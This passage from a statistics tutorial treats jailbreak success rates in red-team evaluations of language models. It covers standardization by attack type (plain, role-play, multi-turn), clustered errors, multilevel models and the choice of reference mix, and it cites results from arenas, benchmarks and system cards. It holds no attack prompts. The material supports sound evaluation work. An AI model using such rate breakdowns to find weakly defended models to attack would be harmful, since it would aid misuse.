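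Chadwick defended the measure before the Statistical Society of London in December 1843. Four weeks later, the actuary F. G. P. Neison replied that no two districts have the same age distribution. He proposed calculating what each district's average would have been if it had London's age distribution. Keiding and Clayton think Neison worked out both direct and indirect standardization over Christmas.

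### Working out the standardized rates

For jailbreaks, attack types take the place of ages. If $w_k$ is the share of type $k$ in the reference mix and $p_k$ is the model's success rate within that type, then

$$\text{standardized rate}=\sum_k w_k\,p_k$$

The crude rate has the same form, except that its weights are the shares of attempts the model happened to receive.

Models A and B together received 2,000 attempts: 800 plain requests, 600 role-play and 600 multi-turn. Pooling them gives a reference mix of 40%, 30% and 30%. This mix is convenient because it includes only attacks that someone made, but other mixes would give different standardized success rates.

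| | Reference share | A's rate | Share × rate | B's rate | Share × rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 40% | 1% | 0.4 | 2% | 0.8 |
| Role-play | 30% | 10% | 3.0 | 15% | 4.5 |
| Multi-turn | 30% | 40% | 12.0 | 50% | 15.0 |
| Standardized rate | | | 15.4% | | 20.3% |

In 1,000 attacks with this mix, A would fail about 154 times and B about 203 times. The crude rates, 23.2% for A and 10.7% for B, put the models in the opposite order. Both standardized rates describe hypothetical tests, and A's 15.4% is comparable only with rates that use the same reference mix.

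### Weighting each attempt

An evaluator can get the same figures by reweighting individual attempts. Each attempt's weight is its type's share of the reference mix divided by that type's share of the model's own mix. For A, the weights are 40/20 = 2 for plain requests, 30/30 = 1 for role-play and 30/50 = 0.6 for multi-turn attacks. A's weighted successes total 2 × 2 + 30 × 1 + 200 × 0.6 = 154 out of 1,000 attempts. B's weights are 2/3, 1 and 3, so its weighted successes total 8 + 45 + 150 = 203.

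The two calculations agree because the model's own shares cancel. With $s_k$ successes in $n_k$ attempts of type $k$, and $N$ attempts in all,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_k s_k\times\frac{w_k}{n_k/N}=\sum_k w_k\,\frac{s_k}{n_k}$$

Weights are handy when the log has one row per attempt, since most statistical software accepts a column of them. They also show how much each attempt affects the standardized rate. One more success among B's multi-turn attempts would raise its rate by 0.3 points, while one more among its plain requests would raise it by less than 0.07.

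Keiding and Clayton point out that standardizing to the pooled population is a form of inverse probability weighting, a standard tool of modern causal analysis. Of the 800 plain requests in the pool, 200 went to A, so a plain request had a 25% chance of going to A. Each of those 200 therefore counts four times, once for itself and three times for plain requests that went to B. (The weights on this scale are 4, 2 and 1.2, twice the earlier ones, because the pool is twice the size of A's log.)

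A's 200 plain requests can represent B's 600 only if the two groups are equally hard to resist. Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025) make the same assumption in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* when they reweight human ratings of AI output to match a different population of raters and texts. They require that there be no "concept drift", meaning that ratings depend on the recorded characteristics in the same way in both populations. The attempts can't confirm that the two groups of requests are equally hard to resist, because nobody made B's plain requests to A.

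### How precise the comparison is

Suppose for now that all attempts are independent. The observed rate for one type is an average of $n_k$ outcomes, each 1 or 0, so its variance is $p_k(1-p_k)/n_k$. Multiplying a quantity by a fixed weight multiplies its variance by the square of the weight, and the variances of independent types add up. The variance of the standardized rate is therefore

$$\sum_k \frac{w_k^2\,p_k(1-p_k)}{n_k}$$

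SAS's *The STDRATE Procedure*, a manual page for statistical software, gives the same sum of squared weights times variances. For the invented data, in squared percentage points, it comes to:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Role-play | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| Multi-turn | 0.43 | 2.25 |
| Total variance | 0.78 | 2.68 |
| Standard error | 0.88 points | 1.64 points |

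*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) combines the standard errors of two separately tested models as $\sqrt{SE_A^2+SE_B^2}$, which gives 1.86 points here. The difference between A and B is −4.9 points, with a 95% interval of −4.9 ± 1.96 × 1.86, or about −8.5 to −1.3. The interval excludes zero, so chance alone is unlikely to explain A's lead.

B's 100 multi-turn attempts account for 84% of the variance of B's standardized rate and 65% of the variance of the difference. These attempts made up a tenth of B's own mix but get 30% of the weight in the standardized rate. With B's own mix as the weights, B's standard error would be 0.87 points. Switching to the pooled mix nearly doubles it, and the increase grows as the two mixes move apart.

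Sending B 400 more plain requests would reduce its standard error by less than 0.01 points. Sending it 400 more multi-turn attempts instead would reduce the standard error to 0.94 points and narrow the interval for the difference to about −7.4 to −2.4, if the success rate stayed at 50%.

An evaluator who knows the reference mix in advance can do better still by dividing attempts in proportion to $w_k\sqrt{p_k(1-p_k)}$, using rough guesses for the rates. For B, this means about 180 plain requests, 340 role-play attempts and 480 multi-turn attempts. With the same total of 1,000 attempts, the standard error falls from 1.64 to 0.99 points.

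### Attempts by the same attacker

These intervals are probably too narrow for most real red-team data, because attempts by one attacker tend to succeed or fail together. A skilled attacker succeeds repeatedly, and one who finds a working template reuses it. *What Victims Take Away* (2026) analyses an online game in which 3,244 players made 415,644 attacks on one another's defences, an average of 128 each. The players modified earlier attacks so often that the analysis groups the texts into families of variants. Similarly, one person's 63 nearly identical successes in Gray Swan's Arena should not be counted as 63 independent pieces of evidence.

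The problem is familiar from ordinary benchmarks. Miller examined DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and found that the standard error was three times as large once it allowed for questions sharing a passage. For a mathematics test that asks each of 250 questions in ten languages, it was 1.9 times as large. The correction adds up the deviations from the average within each cluster before squaring them. If $y_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, $\bar y$ is the average over $n$ attempts, and $c$ runs over attackers, then

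$$SE^2_{\text{clustered}}=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c\Big(\sum_{i\in c}(y_i-\bar y)\Big)^2$$

Suppose ten people made B's 100 multi-turn attempts, ten each. Five of them succeeded eight times each, and the other five succeeded twice each. The rate is still 50%, but each person's total is 3 above or below the expected 5, so the squared standard error is 10 × 9/100² = 0.009. The standard error of the multi-turn rate is therefore 9.5 points, instead of the 5 points that independent attempts would give. This raises the standard error of B's standardized rate to 2.9 points. The interval for the difference now runs from about −10.9 to +1.1 points, so A's lead could be due to which ten people made the attempts.

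The formula covers one rate at a time, but a real attacker may use several attack types against both models. Miller considers resampling unnecessary for simple averages but allows it for more complicated designs, and a standardized comparison with overlapping attackers seems complicated enough to justify it. The usual method is the cluster bootstrap. The evaluator draws attackers at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original log, counting anyone drawn twice as two attackers, and keeps every attempt each attacker made. The evaluator then recalculates both models' type-specific rates, applies the unchanged reference mix and records the difference. After several thousand repetitions, the interval is the range containing the middle 95% of the differences.

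Both models should share the same draw of attackers. If the same experts raised both models' rates, the effect of including or omitting them partly cancels in the difference between the rates, so the interval for that difference is narrower than two separate standard errors would suggest.

A stricter version draws attackers first, then attempts within each chosen attacker. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) compares the two versions on multiple texts by the same individuals and calls the stricter one more conservative, because it also accounts for chance in what each person produces. Either version is much better than resampling single attempts. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) warns that in tests of agents that operate computers, resampling only individual runs "dramatically" understates the uncertainty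 because it ignores differences between scenarios.

The definition of one attacker depends on the exercise. If a log identifies sessions but not people, the evaluator can resample sessions. Uchibeke (2026) did this in *APort Vault* for a contest where two of 790 sessions produced half of the forbidden payments. The interval will still be too narrow if one person opened several sessions. For an automated attacker, the natural unit is a whole search, because each attempt in it builds on earlier ones. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) resamples entire searches within each of three types of attacker, along with the test questions, 10,000 times. The resulting intervals reflect how results could vary with a different random start, but not with a fourth type of attacker.

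Resampling works poorly with few attackers. If only two of B's 20 attackers made multi-turn attempts, about 12% of the resamples would include neither of them (0.9²⁰), and in those resamples B would have no multi-turn rate to standardize. Resampling those two separately from the other 18 would prevent this, but two people are too few to estimate how much multi-turn attackers differ.

### Attack types with few attempts

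According to SAS, direct standardization is suitable when there is enough data for a stable rate in every category. *Standardize and Compare Two Rates*, from the statistical package StatsDirect, suggests at least 25 events overall and at least one in each category. Models A and B both meet these minimums, although A's rate for plain requests is based on only two successes.

When no attack in a category succeeds, the variance formula gives zero, which understates the uncertainty. Suppose A had received only 20 plain requests and refused them all. Its estimated rate would be 0% with a standard error of 0, even though a true rate as high as 13.9% would still produce 20 refusals in a row 5% of the time. Because plain requests make up 40% of the reference mix, this category alone could make A's standardized rate up to 5.6 points too low, which is more than A's lead over B.

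The bootstrap has the same problem, since resampling 20 refusals can only produce refusals, which gives an interval of zero width. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* proposes adding an artificial observation to the data. Some resamples then include it, which keeps the interval from having zero width.

### Attack types that nobody tried

If nobody tried an attack type on a model, the model's success rate for that type, $s_k/n_k$, is 0/0, and no choice of weights can fix that. Leaving the type out of the sum treats its rate as zero, which makes the model look safer because of a gap in its testing.

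Suppose the contractors had never tried multi-turn attacks on B. Plain requests and role-play would contribute 0.8 + 4.5 = 5.3 points to B's standardized rate, and the unknown multi-turn rate could add anything from 0 to 30, so the standardized rate would be between 5.3% and 35.3%. This range requires no assumptions, but it includes A's 15.4%, so it can't be used to rank the two models. B would be safer overall only if its multi-turn rate were below about 34% ((15.4 − 5.3)/0.3), compared with A's 40%. An evaluator might reasonably doubt that, since B did worse than A on both other attack types, but would have no multi-turn data on B to confirm it.

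Sometimes the gap is permanent, as it was for the Arena's text-only models, which couldn't process attacks in screenshots. For such a model, the evaluator has to choose a reference mix without those attacks or report that the comparison excludes them.

*Restricting to shared types.* The simplest remedy is to drop any attack type that some model didn't face and rescale the remaining shares to 100%. Without multi-turn attacks, the reference mix becomes 57% plain requests and 43% role-play, and the standardized rates are 4.9% for A and 7.6% for B. This requires no guessing, but the rates now cover only plain requests and role-play. They would represent the models' overall safety only if the models ranked the same way on multi-turn attacks, which cause most of the failures here.

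*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) used this approach with three Claude models. Over the two attack families that all three faced, 2.72% of attempts succeeded against Fable 5, 5.76% against Opus 4.8 and 8.19% against Fable 5.1. These pooled rates still depend on how many attempts each model received from each family. The order was the same for persuasion alone (0.42%, 3.00% and 7.63%), which makes a misranking less likely. One campaign against Fable 5 covered only 27 of its 55 subcategories, so an attack family may appear in a model's log but be only partly tested.

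*Merging types.* Combining a thin type with a similar one fills the gap but can bring back the original problem. If the evaluator merges role-play and multi-turn attacks, A's rate for the merged type is 230 of 800, or 28.8%, and B's is 95 of 400, or 23.8%. The merged type has 60% of the reference mix, so the standardized rates become 17.7% for A and 15.1% for B, and B again appears safer even though it is the less safe model. This happens because most of A's attempts in the merged type were multi-turn and most of B's were role-play, and standardization can't adjust for that difference once the types are merged.

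Merging plain requests with role-play distorts the comparison less. The standardized rates become 16.5% and 19.4%, which keeps the models in the right order but shrinks the gap from 4.9 points to 3.0. Types with equal success rates don't need separating, so comparing success rates as well as names helps in deciding which types to merge.

If the model is still available, the best remedy is to collect more attempts of the missing type. These need to resemble the attempts the other model received, with similar attackers, goals and numbers of tries. The model behind a commercial service may have changed since the original exercise. If it has, the evaluator should test both versions on some of the old attacks.

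Even a large log can have too few attempts in some cells. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) examines 15,960 runs of attacks on AI agents that arrived through either a service's response or a local file. After adjustment for the attack method and the kind of risk, the odds of an unsafe action were 1.15 times as high for service responses, with a 95% interval from 0.63 to 2.02. Only one attack method appeared with both routes, in 195 pairs of tasks for service responses and 12 for local files. The regression still produced an estimate in all 2,000 resamples. Because regression software fills gaps by extrapolating and may give no warning, an evaluator should count the attempts in each cell before fitting a regression.

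### Multilevel models with poststratification

A multilevel model estimates each cell's rate partly from its own data and partly from related cells, which statisticians call partial pooling. A cell with little data then need not be discarded or trusted on its own. Poststratification averages the estimated rates, weighting each by its cell's share of the reference mix. Election forecasters combine the two methods to estimate opinion in districts where they have polled only a few people. Truong and colleagues used the same averaging step to restore a benchmark's original balance of difficulty.

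The pull towards related data is easiest to see with a single cell. If $\mu$ is the rate expected from elsewhere and $m$ is the number of attempts that expectation is worth, the estimate is

$$\hat p=\frac{s+m\mu}{n+m}$$

*Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation* (2026) uses this rule to predict how systems will do on new benchmarks. It takes $\mu$ from public results and sets $m$ to 2, so that a few outcomes outweigh the expectation. With $\mu$ = 40%, four successes in four attempts give an estimate of 80% instead of 100%, and 50 successes in 100 attempts give 49.8%. With no attempts, the estimate equals the expectation, 40%.

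A full multilevel model learns the expectation and its strength from the data. For jailbreaks, a simple version for model $j$ and attack type $k$ is

$$\text{logit}(p_{jk})=\alpha+u_j+v_k+z_{jk}$$

where $\alpha$ is the overall level, $u_j$ is how easily model $j$ breaks in general, $v_k$ is how strong type $k$ is in general, and $z_{jk}$ is any special weakness of that model to that type. The model treats the $z_{jk}$ as draws from a normal distribution centred on zero. If the data suggest that special weaknesses are small, it pulls thin cells strongly towards $\alpha+u_j+v_k$. If they are large, it leaves the cells closer to their own observed rates. The evaluator can add a term for each attacker, which deals with clustering at the same time.

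The statistical model estimates an empty cell from $\alpha+u_j+v_k$ alone. Across plain requests and role-play, B's odds of failing are about 1.6 times A's. If the same ratio held for multi-turn attacks, A's rate of 40% would imply about 52% for B, which is close to the 50% in the full data. B's standardized rate would then be 20.9% instead of 20.3%. But this works because the invented models have no notable weaknesses to particular attack types.

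The same change in attacks may well affect real models differently. *Same Model, Different Weakness*, a study of jailbreaks in English and Spanish, gave four models the same 363 scenarios in both languages. With text-only prompts, Qwen Omni's attack success rate was 30.5% in English and 36.4% in Spanish. If an evaluator had not tested it in Spanish and had instead used the average change in the other three models' log-odds, the predicted Spanish rate would have been about 21%. The predicted ranking would also have been wrong, because Pixtral Large was more vulnerable than Qwen Omni in English but less vulnerable in Spanish.

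That study also applies a multilevel model to red-team data. The multilevel model includes terms for each scenario and each of the 18 people who rated the responses, because both affect whether a response counts as harmful. It also lets the effect of language vary with the tested model and the attack strategy, which allowed the study to find that role-play became less effective in Spanish. Every tested model received every scenario, so the multilevel model didn't have to fill any empty cells.

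The UK's AI Security Institute has built software for this kind of analysis. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates it on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The estimated success rates were 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning. The plain average over all questions is about 78%, because most of them are reasoning questions. The multilevel model instead estimated overall performance at roughly two thirds, midway between the two domains, with a much wider interval.

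That overall figure weights the two domains equally, whatever the reference mix, so it isn't a directly standardized rate. To get one, the evaluator still has to poststratify by multiplying each type's estimated rate by its reference share and adding up the results. The software draws several thousand plausible sets of rates, and repeating the calculation for each set gives an interval for the standardized rate.

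*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a later comparison using the same software, found that the cluster bootstrap's estimates varied considerably when data were scarce. In a test of agents, the multilevel model's estimates of how much extra reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data. This suggests using the bootstrap when there are many attackers and plenty of data in each cell, and a multilevel model otherwise.

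The added stability comes from added assumptions. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary from the US standards agency, describes tests of similar statistical models on benchmark results from 22 language models. The statistical models gave narrower intervals than simpler methods when they fitted the data well. The agency notes that they rely on more assumptions but also provide ways to check some of them.

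Two models and three attack types give only six cells, which contain very little information about how large special weaknesses usually are, so the assumed size will depend largely on the evaluator's initial guess. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) had far more data. It fitted a multilevel model to 29,923 results from 54 models on nine benchmarks, including a term for models that do unusually well or badly on a particular benchmark. A red team with only a few models could borrow an estimate from a larger exercise, or try several values and see whether the ranking changes.

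Partial pooling also can't correct for a difference that the log doesn't record. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) makes this point about confounding in general. If A's attackers were more skilled but the log doesn't record it, the multilevel model will attribute their extra successes to a weakness in A and carry that error into its estimate for any attack type with few attempts against A.

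## Choosing the reference mix

The comparison of Models A and B used their pooled attempts as the reference mix, which was 40% plain requests, 30% role-play and 30% multi-turn attacks. Direct standardization works equally well with any other mix, but for some models a different mix reverses their ranking.

An invented Model D (unrelated to the D in the earlier example about refused requests) resists multi-turn attacks better than A but fails more often on plain requests. In 1,000 test attempts, it failed on 16 of 400 plain requests, 36 of 300 role-play attempts and 90 of 300 multi-turn attempts.

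| | Plain requests | Role-play | Multi-turn | Standardized, 40/30/30 | Standardized, 80/15/5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1% | 10% | 40% | 15.4% | 4.3% |
| Model B | 2% | 15% | 50% | 20.3% | 6.4% |
| Model D | 4% | 12% | 30% | 14.2% | 6.5% |

D is the safest of the three under the first mix and the least safe under the second, though only just behind B.

### The break-even share

Let $w_P$, $w_R$ and $w_M$ be the reference shares of plain requests, role-play and multi-turn attacks. A's rate minus D's, in percentage points, is

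$$-3w_P-2w_R+10w_M$$

The shares add up to 1, so $w_P = 1-w_R-w_M$, and the gap becomes $13w_M+w_R-3$. It is zero when

$$w_M=\frac{3-w_R}{13}$$

With role-play fixed at 15%, the two models tie at a multi-turn share of about 22%. A is safer below that share and D is safer above it. The role-play share has little effect on this break-even point, which is 23.1% without any role-play and falls to a minimum of 16.7% when there are no plain requests.

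A has a lower jailbreak success rate than B for every attack type, so no reference mix can make them tie or put B ahead. The mix still affects the size of A's lead, which ranges from 1 point with only plain requests to 10 points with only multi-turn attacks. The lead is 4.9 points under the first mix and about 2 under the second.

An evaluator should look at the type-specific rates before arguing about the mix, because if one model has a lower jailbreak success rate for every attack type, the choice of mix affects only the size of its lead.

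### What each mix measures

Chouldechova and colleagues want evaluators to state which attack goals matter, and how much, before comparing success rates. A reference mix likewise specifies how much each attack type matters. Five kinds are in use or easy to construct, and each suits a different question.

| Reference mix | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Pooled test attempts | How would the models have compared if each had faced this exercise's combined attacks? |
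| Equal weights | How does a model do on the average attack type? |
| Observed misuse traffic | What share of the attacks that people already make would succeed? |
| Threat model weighted by severity | How much harm would the successful attacks do? |
| Fixed suite | How do models compare on a test that stays the same? |

Pooling the test attempts on all the models to get the reference mix requires no outside data and gives the most weight to the types with the most attempts, which helps precision. But the pool changes with the list of models and with how much testing each received. If testers had instead made 2,000 attempts on D, with 90% plain requests and 5% each of the other types, the pool for A, B and D would be 65% plain requests, 17.5% role-play and 17.5% multi-turn. At the same type-specific rates, A would then score 9.4% and D just under 10%, so D would lose first place because testers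 had sent it a lot of plain requests.

One option is to weight every attack type equally. According to Keiding and Clayton, the British statistician Udny Yule spent twelve pages of a 1934 paper on the same approach to death rates, a simple average of all age-specific rates. This approach is appealing because it needs no standard population. For jailbreaks, it gives success rates of 17.0% for A and 15.3% for D.

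However, equal weights depend on how the evaluator divides attacks into types. Suppose the evaluator splits plain requests into three harm categories and each model's rate is the same in all three. Three of the five types are now plain requests, so multi-turn attacks fall from a third of the mix to a fifth. A now scores 10.6% and D 10.8%, so their order changes even though the split added no information about either model.

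The MLCommons benchmark comes close to equal weights. Maple and colleagues used the same number of requests for each hazard and roughly the same number of attacked prompts for each of the eleven attacks they counted. The rate of unsafe responses averaged 35.7% for role-play and templates, 32.8% for attacks that wrap the request in a structured format, and between 12.0% and 14.9% for encoding tricks, direct overrides and small perturbations of the text. Replacing one role-play attack with one from the last group would lower the overall rate by about two points, roughly a quarter of the 7.57 points that jailbreaking added over plain requests.

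A reference mix with many encoding attacks may also make weaker models look safer than they are. Maple and colleagues point out that a model must be able to decode a disguised request before the attack can work. A less capable model may respond harmlessly only because it hasn't understood the request.

A company that wants to estimate how often jailbreaks will succeed after release can weight attacks by their frequency in observed misuse traffic. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a related method for behaviour in general, which runs a new model on earlier users' conversations.

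Some evidence suggests that this mix predicts changes between models better than a deliberately difficult one. The post *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports a test on GPT-5.4. For categories of bad behaviour whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replayed traffic predicted the direction of change 92% of the time. A set of challenging prompts was right 54% of the time, close to chance. The test covered many kinds of undesired behaviour, so the advantage may be smaller for jailbreaks alone.

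OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 (the safety document published with the model) gives scores for each category on challenging prompts, and separate estimates for a sample resembling real traffic. In its GPT-5.6 card, the company warns that error rates on the challenging prompts don't represent average traffic, because it built the set around cases its existing models handled badly.

Traffic is an awkward source for a jailbreak reference mix. Outsiders rarely have the logs, and a company can only count the attacks it recognises. The share of each attack type also depends on the model being attacked. Attackers who learn that a model refuses plain requests will probably stop sending them, so traffic from an older model may not reflect the attacks a newer one would face.

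*Threat model weighted by severity.* Frequency alone treats every success as equally bad. If a successful attack of type $k$ does harm $h_k$ on average, the expected harm per attack is

$$\sum_k w_k\,h_k\,p_k$$

This amounts to replacing each share $w_k$ with one proportional to $w_kh_k$. Suppose real misuse follows the 80/15/5 mix, which favours A, and attackers use multi-turn attacks mainly for their most dangerous goals. If a successful plain request or role-play attempt does one unit of harm and a successful multi-turn attack does $h$ units, attacks on A and D do equal harm when $h = 5.4$. At higher values of $h$, D is the better choice, even though more attacks succeed against it.

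Nobody knows such harm ratios precisely, so evaluators usually give all the weight to the gravest risks. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI Security Leaderboard*, for the research organisation FAR.AI. Their tests covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, as well as cyberattacks. They expect a model with weak safeguards in these domains to be weak elsewhere too, since developers have worked hardest on biological weapons and cyberattacks.

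Timm and colleagues counted "universal" jailbreaks, which succeeded on more than 75% of requests in at least one of the five domains. The count needs no weights across domains because one domain is enough. This suits a threat model in which attackers look for the weakest point, but it can hide a change that weights would reveal. Grok 4.5 had no universal jailbreaks for biological weapons, whereas experts had found ten for Grok 4.3. In each of the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more. Grok 4.5 would therefore be preferable to someone worried chiefly about biological weapons, but perhaps not to someone worried about the other domains.

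Choosing which techniques to include also means choosing a mix. Timm and colleagues built one sample of 1,000 jailbreaks by combining known techniques at random, and another of 500 with expert guidance.

| Universal jailbreaks found | Random, of 1,000 | Expert-guided, of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

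The models rank in the same order in both columns, so a reader can trust the ranking without deciding which set is more realistic. The size of the difference is less certain, since Grok had 3.5 times as many universal jailbreaks per sample as Gemini in the random set but 1.7 times as many in the expert set. Neither column distinguishes between the two models that had no universal jailbreaks.

*Fixed suite.* A stored set of attacks gives every model the same mix, but people often choose the attacks by seeing what broke earlier models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fixed set of prompts about biological risks, violence and cybersecurity. Attacking models, instructed to jailbreak past GPT models, wrote the prompts. OpenAI says it therefore expected the lower refusal rates of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

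A new model therefore has an advantage over its predecessors on such a set, even if it is no safer overall, because the attacks target the older models' weaknesses and its own may be different. Training against the same attackers would add to the advantage, so OpenAI had half the prompts written by a separate attacker whose attacks it had not used in training. That addresses training on similar attacks, but it can't remove the selection against older models.

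Maple and colleagues tried to prevent this bias by not testing any model that had helped create the attacks. They later noticed that one tested model, a Qwen 2.5 model, had helped generate the prompts for one attack, and they calculated how much this could matter. If $R$ is the model's overall rate of unsafe responses under attack and the affected attack makes up an eleventh of its prompts, leaving that attack out lowers the rate by at most $(1-R)/10$. With $R$ = 30%, that is at most seven percentage points. They kept the model in the results and report that its grade would have been the same without the attack.

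Their requests don't represent real misuse either. Maple and colleagues started with requests that had drawn unsafe responses from at least two of twelve models, favoured those that most models had handled safely, and had reviewers choose clear ones that were easy to transform. This is reasonable for a test of jailbreaks, because a request that every model already answers can't show whether a jailbreak works. But the resulting rate doesn't estimate how often attacks succeed in practice.

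### The Arena's replay pool

The replay after Gray Swan's Arena shows how much the composition of a fixed set can matter. Dziemian and colleagues drew its 2,679 attacks from the contest's successes, taking up to nine for each combination of model and scenario. Of these, 344 had succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model that broke most often, and only 44 against Claude Opus 4.5. The limit of nine made the set much more balanced than the contest, where successes against Gemini outnumbered those against Opus by roughly 28 to 1 (about 1,670 to 60), but a ratio of nearly 8 to 1 remained.

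The source of an attack strongly affected how well it worked on other models. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus succeeded in 44% to 81% of trials against each of the other models. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus and worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 1% of the time, but they succeeded in 25% to 64% of trials against more vulnerable models. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that breaking a well-defended model requires exploiting a weakness that many models share, while simpler tricks are enough for the others. They also caution that attacks that broke the less robust models dominate the pool.

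Dziemian and colleagues counted each attack once, which gave Opus a success rate of 2.5%. One alternative is to give every source model the same weight, so that each of the 13 sources makes up 7.7% of the mix. Opus's own attacks would then count almost five times as much as their 1.6% share of the pool. The published ranges are enough to put limits on the result. When rerun on Opus, its own attacks succeeded at least half the time, Sonnet's at least 12% of the time, and those from GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 at least 1% each. Even if no other source's attacks had worked on Opus at all, the equally weighted average would be

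$$\frac{50+12+1+1+1}{13}=5\%$$

That is twice the published figure, and the true average could be as high as about 9%.

The opposite correction is to leave out each target's own attacks. People selected those attacks because they worked on that model, so including them inflates its rate. About 67 attacks succeeded against Opus in the replay, and between 22 and 44 of those were its own. Leaving out its own attacks lowers its rate to between 0.9% and 1.7%. Gemini's rate hardly changes. If half of its own 344 attacks worked again, leaving out all 344 would lower its rate only from 45% to 44%.

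Opus's rate could therefore range from about 1% to 9%, depending on how the evaluator weights the same trials. Its advantage over Sonnet is much more certain. Under equal weights, similar limits put Sonnet's rate at 9.5% or more, above Opus's highest possible rate. Only Opus's own attacks could make it look more vulnerable than another model, because they succeeded against it at least half the time but against some other model only 44% of the time.

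Leaving out a target's own attacks also has a drawback, because every target then faces a different pool. Opus would lose 44 attacks and Gemini 344. To compare two models, it is better to drop the attacks that came from either of them and run both on the rest. For Gemini and Qwen3 VL, this would leave 2,059 attacks.

### An objection from 1915

Keiding and Clayton recount that Karl Pearson and J. F. Tocher, in a 1915 paper on how to test whether two populations have the same death rates, pointed out that different standard populations give different answers and that people would usually object to any particular standard. International statisticians had already debated the best standard age distribution over several biennial meetings.

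Pearson and Tocher proposed to let the data choose the weights. They took whichever weights made the difference between the two populations most significant, and then allowed for having picked the best ones. The calculation reduces to adding up the evidence from each age group separately. For two models with type-specific rates $p_k$ and $q_k$, it is

$$Q^2=\sum_k\frac{(p_k-q_k)^2}{V_k}$$

where $V_k$ is the variance that the difference within type $k$ would have if the models were equally safe against it. For A and D, the three types contribute 4.1, 0.6 and 8.1, for a total of about 12.8. If the models were equally safe against every type, chance would produce a total that large only about once in 200 comparisons. Yet their standardized rates under the 40/30/30 mix differ by only 1.2 points, with a standard error of about 1.4, which gives no reason to think they differ at all. The standardized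 comparison misses the difference because A's advantage on plain requests and D's on multi-turn attacks mostly cancel.

The test shows that two models fail in different ways, but a buyer can't use it to choose between them. For A and D, the weights that maximize the test statistic have one sign for multi-turn attacks and the opposite sign for the other two types. An attack mix can't have negative shares, so these weights don't describe one. Pearson and Tocher called such weights "irrational", although they thought it an advantage that their test could detect differences in opposite directions.

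A ranking therefore still needs a mix that somebody has chosen, and the practical replies to the objection limit the damage from that choice.

*Fixing the mix in advance.* Anyone who has seen the rates for A and D can pick the winner by setting the multi-turn share above or below 22%. Publishing the mix and the reasons for it before testing prevents this. The mix may still be poor, but it won't have been chosen to favour a model.

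Evaluators should publish the success rate for each attack type and the number of attempts behind it, so that readers can apply their own mix. The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa warned in 1964 that no single summary could replace a detailed comparison of the specific rates. Publishing these figures reveals much less than publishing the attacks themselves, but it can still carry risks. Maple and colleagues expect to keep publishing results for weapons of mass destruction only as averages over all models, because a result for a single model could point attackers to a weak one. An evaluator that can't publish type-specific rates can at least publish standardized rates under several mixes.

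The mix should have a version number, because test sets have to change as attacks become outdated and models reach perfect scores. OpenAI said in its 2025 card for GPT-5 that it would stop publishing a standard set on which its recent models were nearly perfect. For GPT-6 Astra, it dropped two older prompt-injection tests. It reran several earlier models on the current tests and warned readers not to compare the results directly with scores from earlier cards. Timm and colleagues call their set of techniques Version 1.0 and plan to revise it periodically.

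Jailbreak results can differ between versions of a benchmark even when safety has not changed. Jailbreaking raised the rate of unsafe responses by 19.8 points in version 0.5 of the MLCommons benchmark and by 7.57 points in version 1.0. Maple and colleagues warn against reading the smaller rise as progress, because the models, requests, attacks and judge had all changed. For the three smaller models in version 1.0, the average rise was about 21 points, close to the version 0.5 figure.

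The Gray Swan test has changed in a similar way. OpenAI reports 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, using 1,810 attacks from two contests in 2026. Each figure is the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, averaged over target behaviours. These figures can't be compared with the 2.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, which came from a different pool of attacks, with one try per attack and no averaging over behaviours.

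Running a few of the same models on the old and new versions separates the two effects. If only the shares have changed, the evaluator doesn't need new attempts. Model A's rate falls from 15.4% to 4.3% when the mix changes from 40/30/30 to 80/15/5. Publishing both figures would stop readers from concluding that A had improved. If the attacks within a type have changed as well, the evaluator has to test the old models again.

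The evaluator should report the range of mixes over which the ranking holds. A is safer than D if multi-turn attacks make up less than about 17% of the mix, and D is safer if they make up more than 23%. In between, the ranking depends on the role-play share. With more attack types, the evaluator can set a plausible minimum and maximum for each share. The gap between two models is linear in the shares, so its largest and smallest values are at the corners of that range, and the evaluator only needs to check those. If role-play could be anywhere from 10% to 30% and multi-turn from 5% to 15%, A leads D by 0.75 to 2.25 points. If multi-turn could be as high as 30%, D leads at both corners with that share and A still leads at the other two, so the ranking depends on the mix.

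The range should also allow for chance. With role-play at 15% and 1,000 attempts per model, the 95% interval for the gap between A and D includes zero for multi-turn shares from about 6% to 49%, even if all attempts are independent. Ten times as many attempts would narrow this band to about 17–28%.

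## Indirect standardization: comparing observed with expected successes

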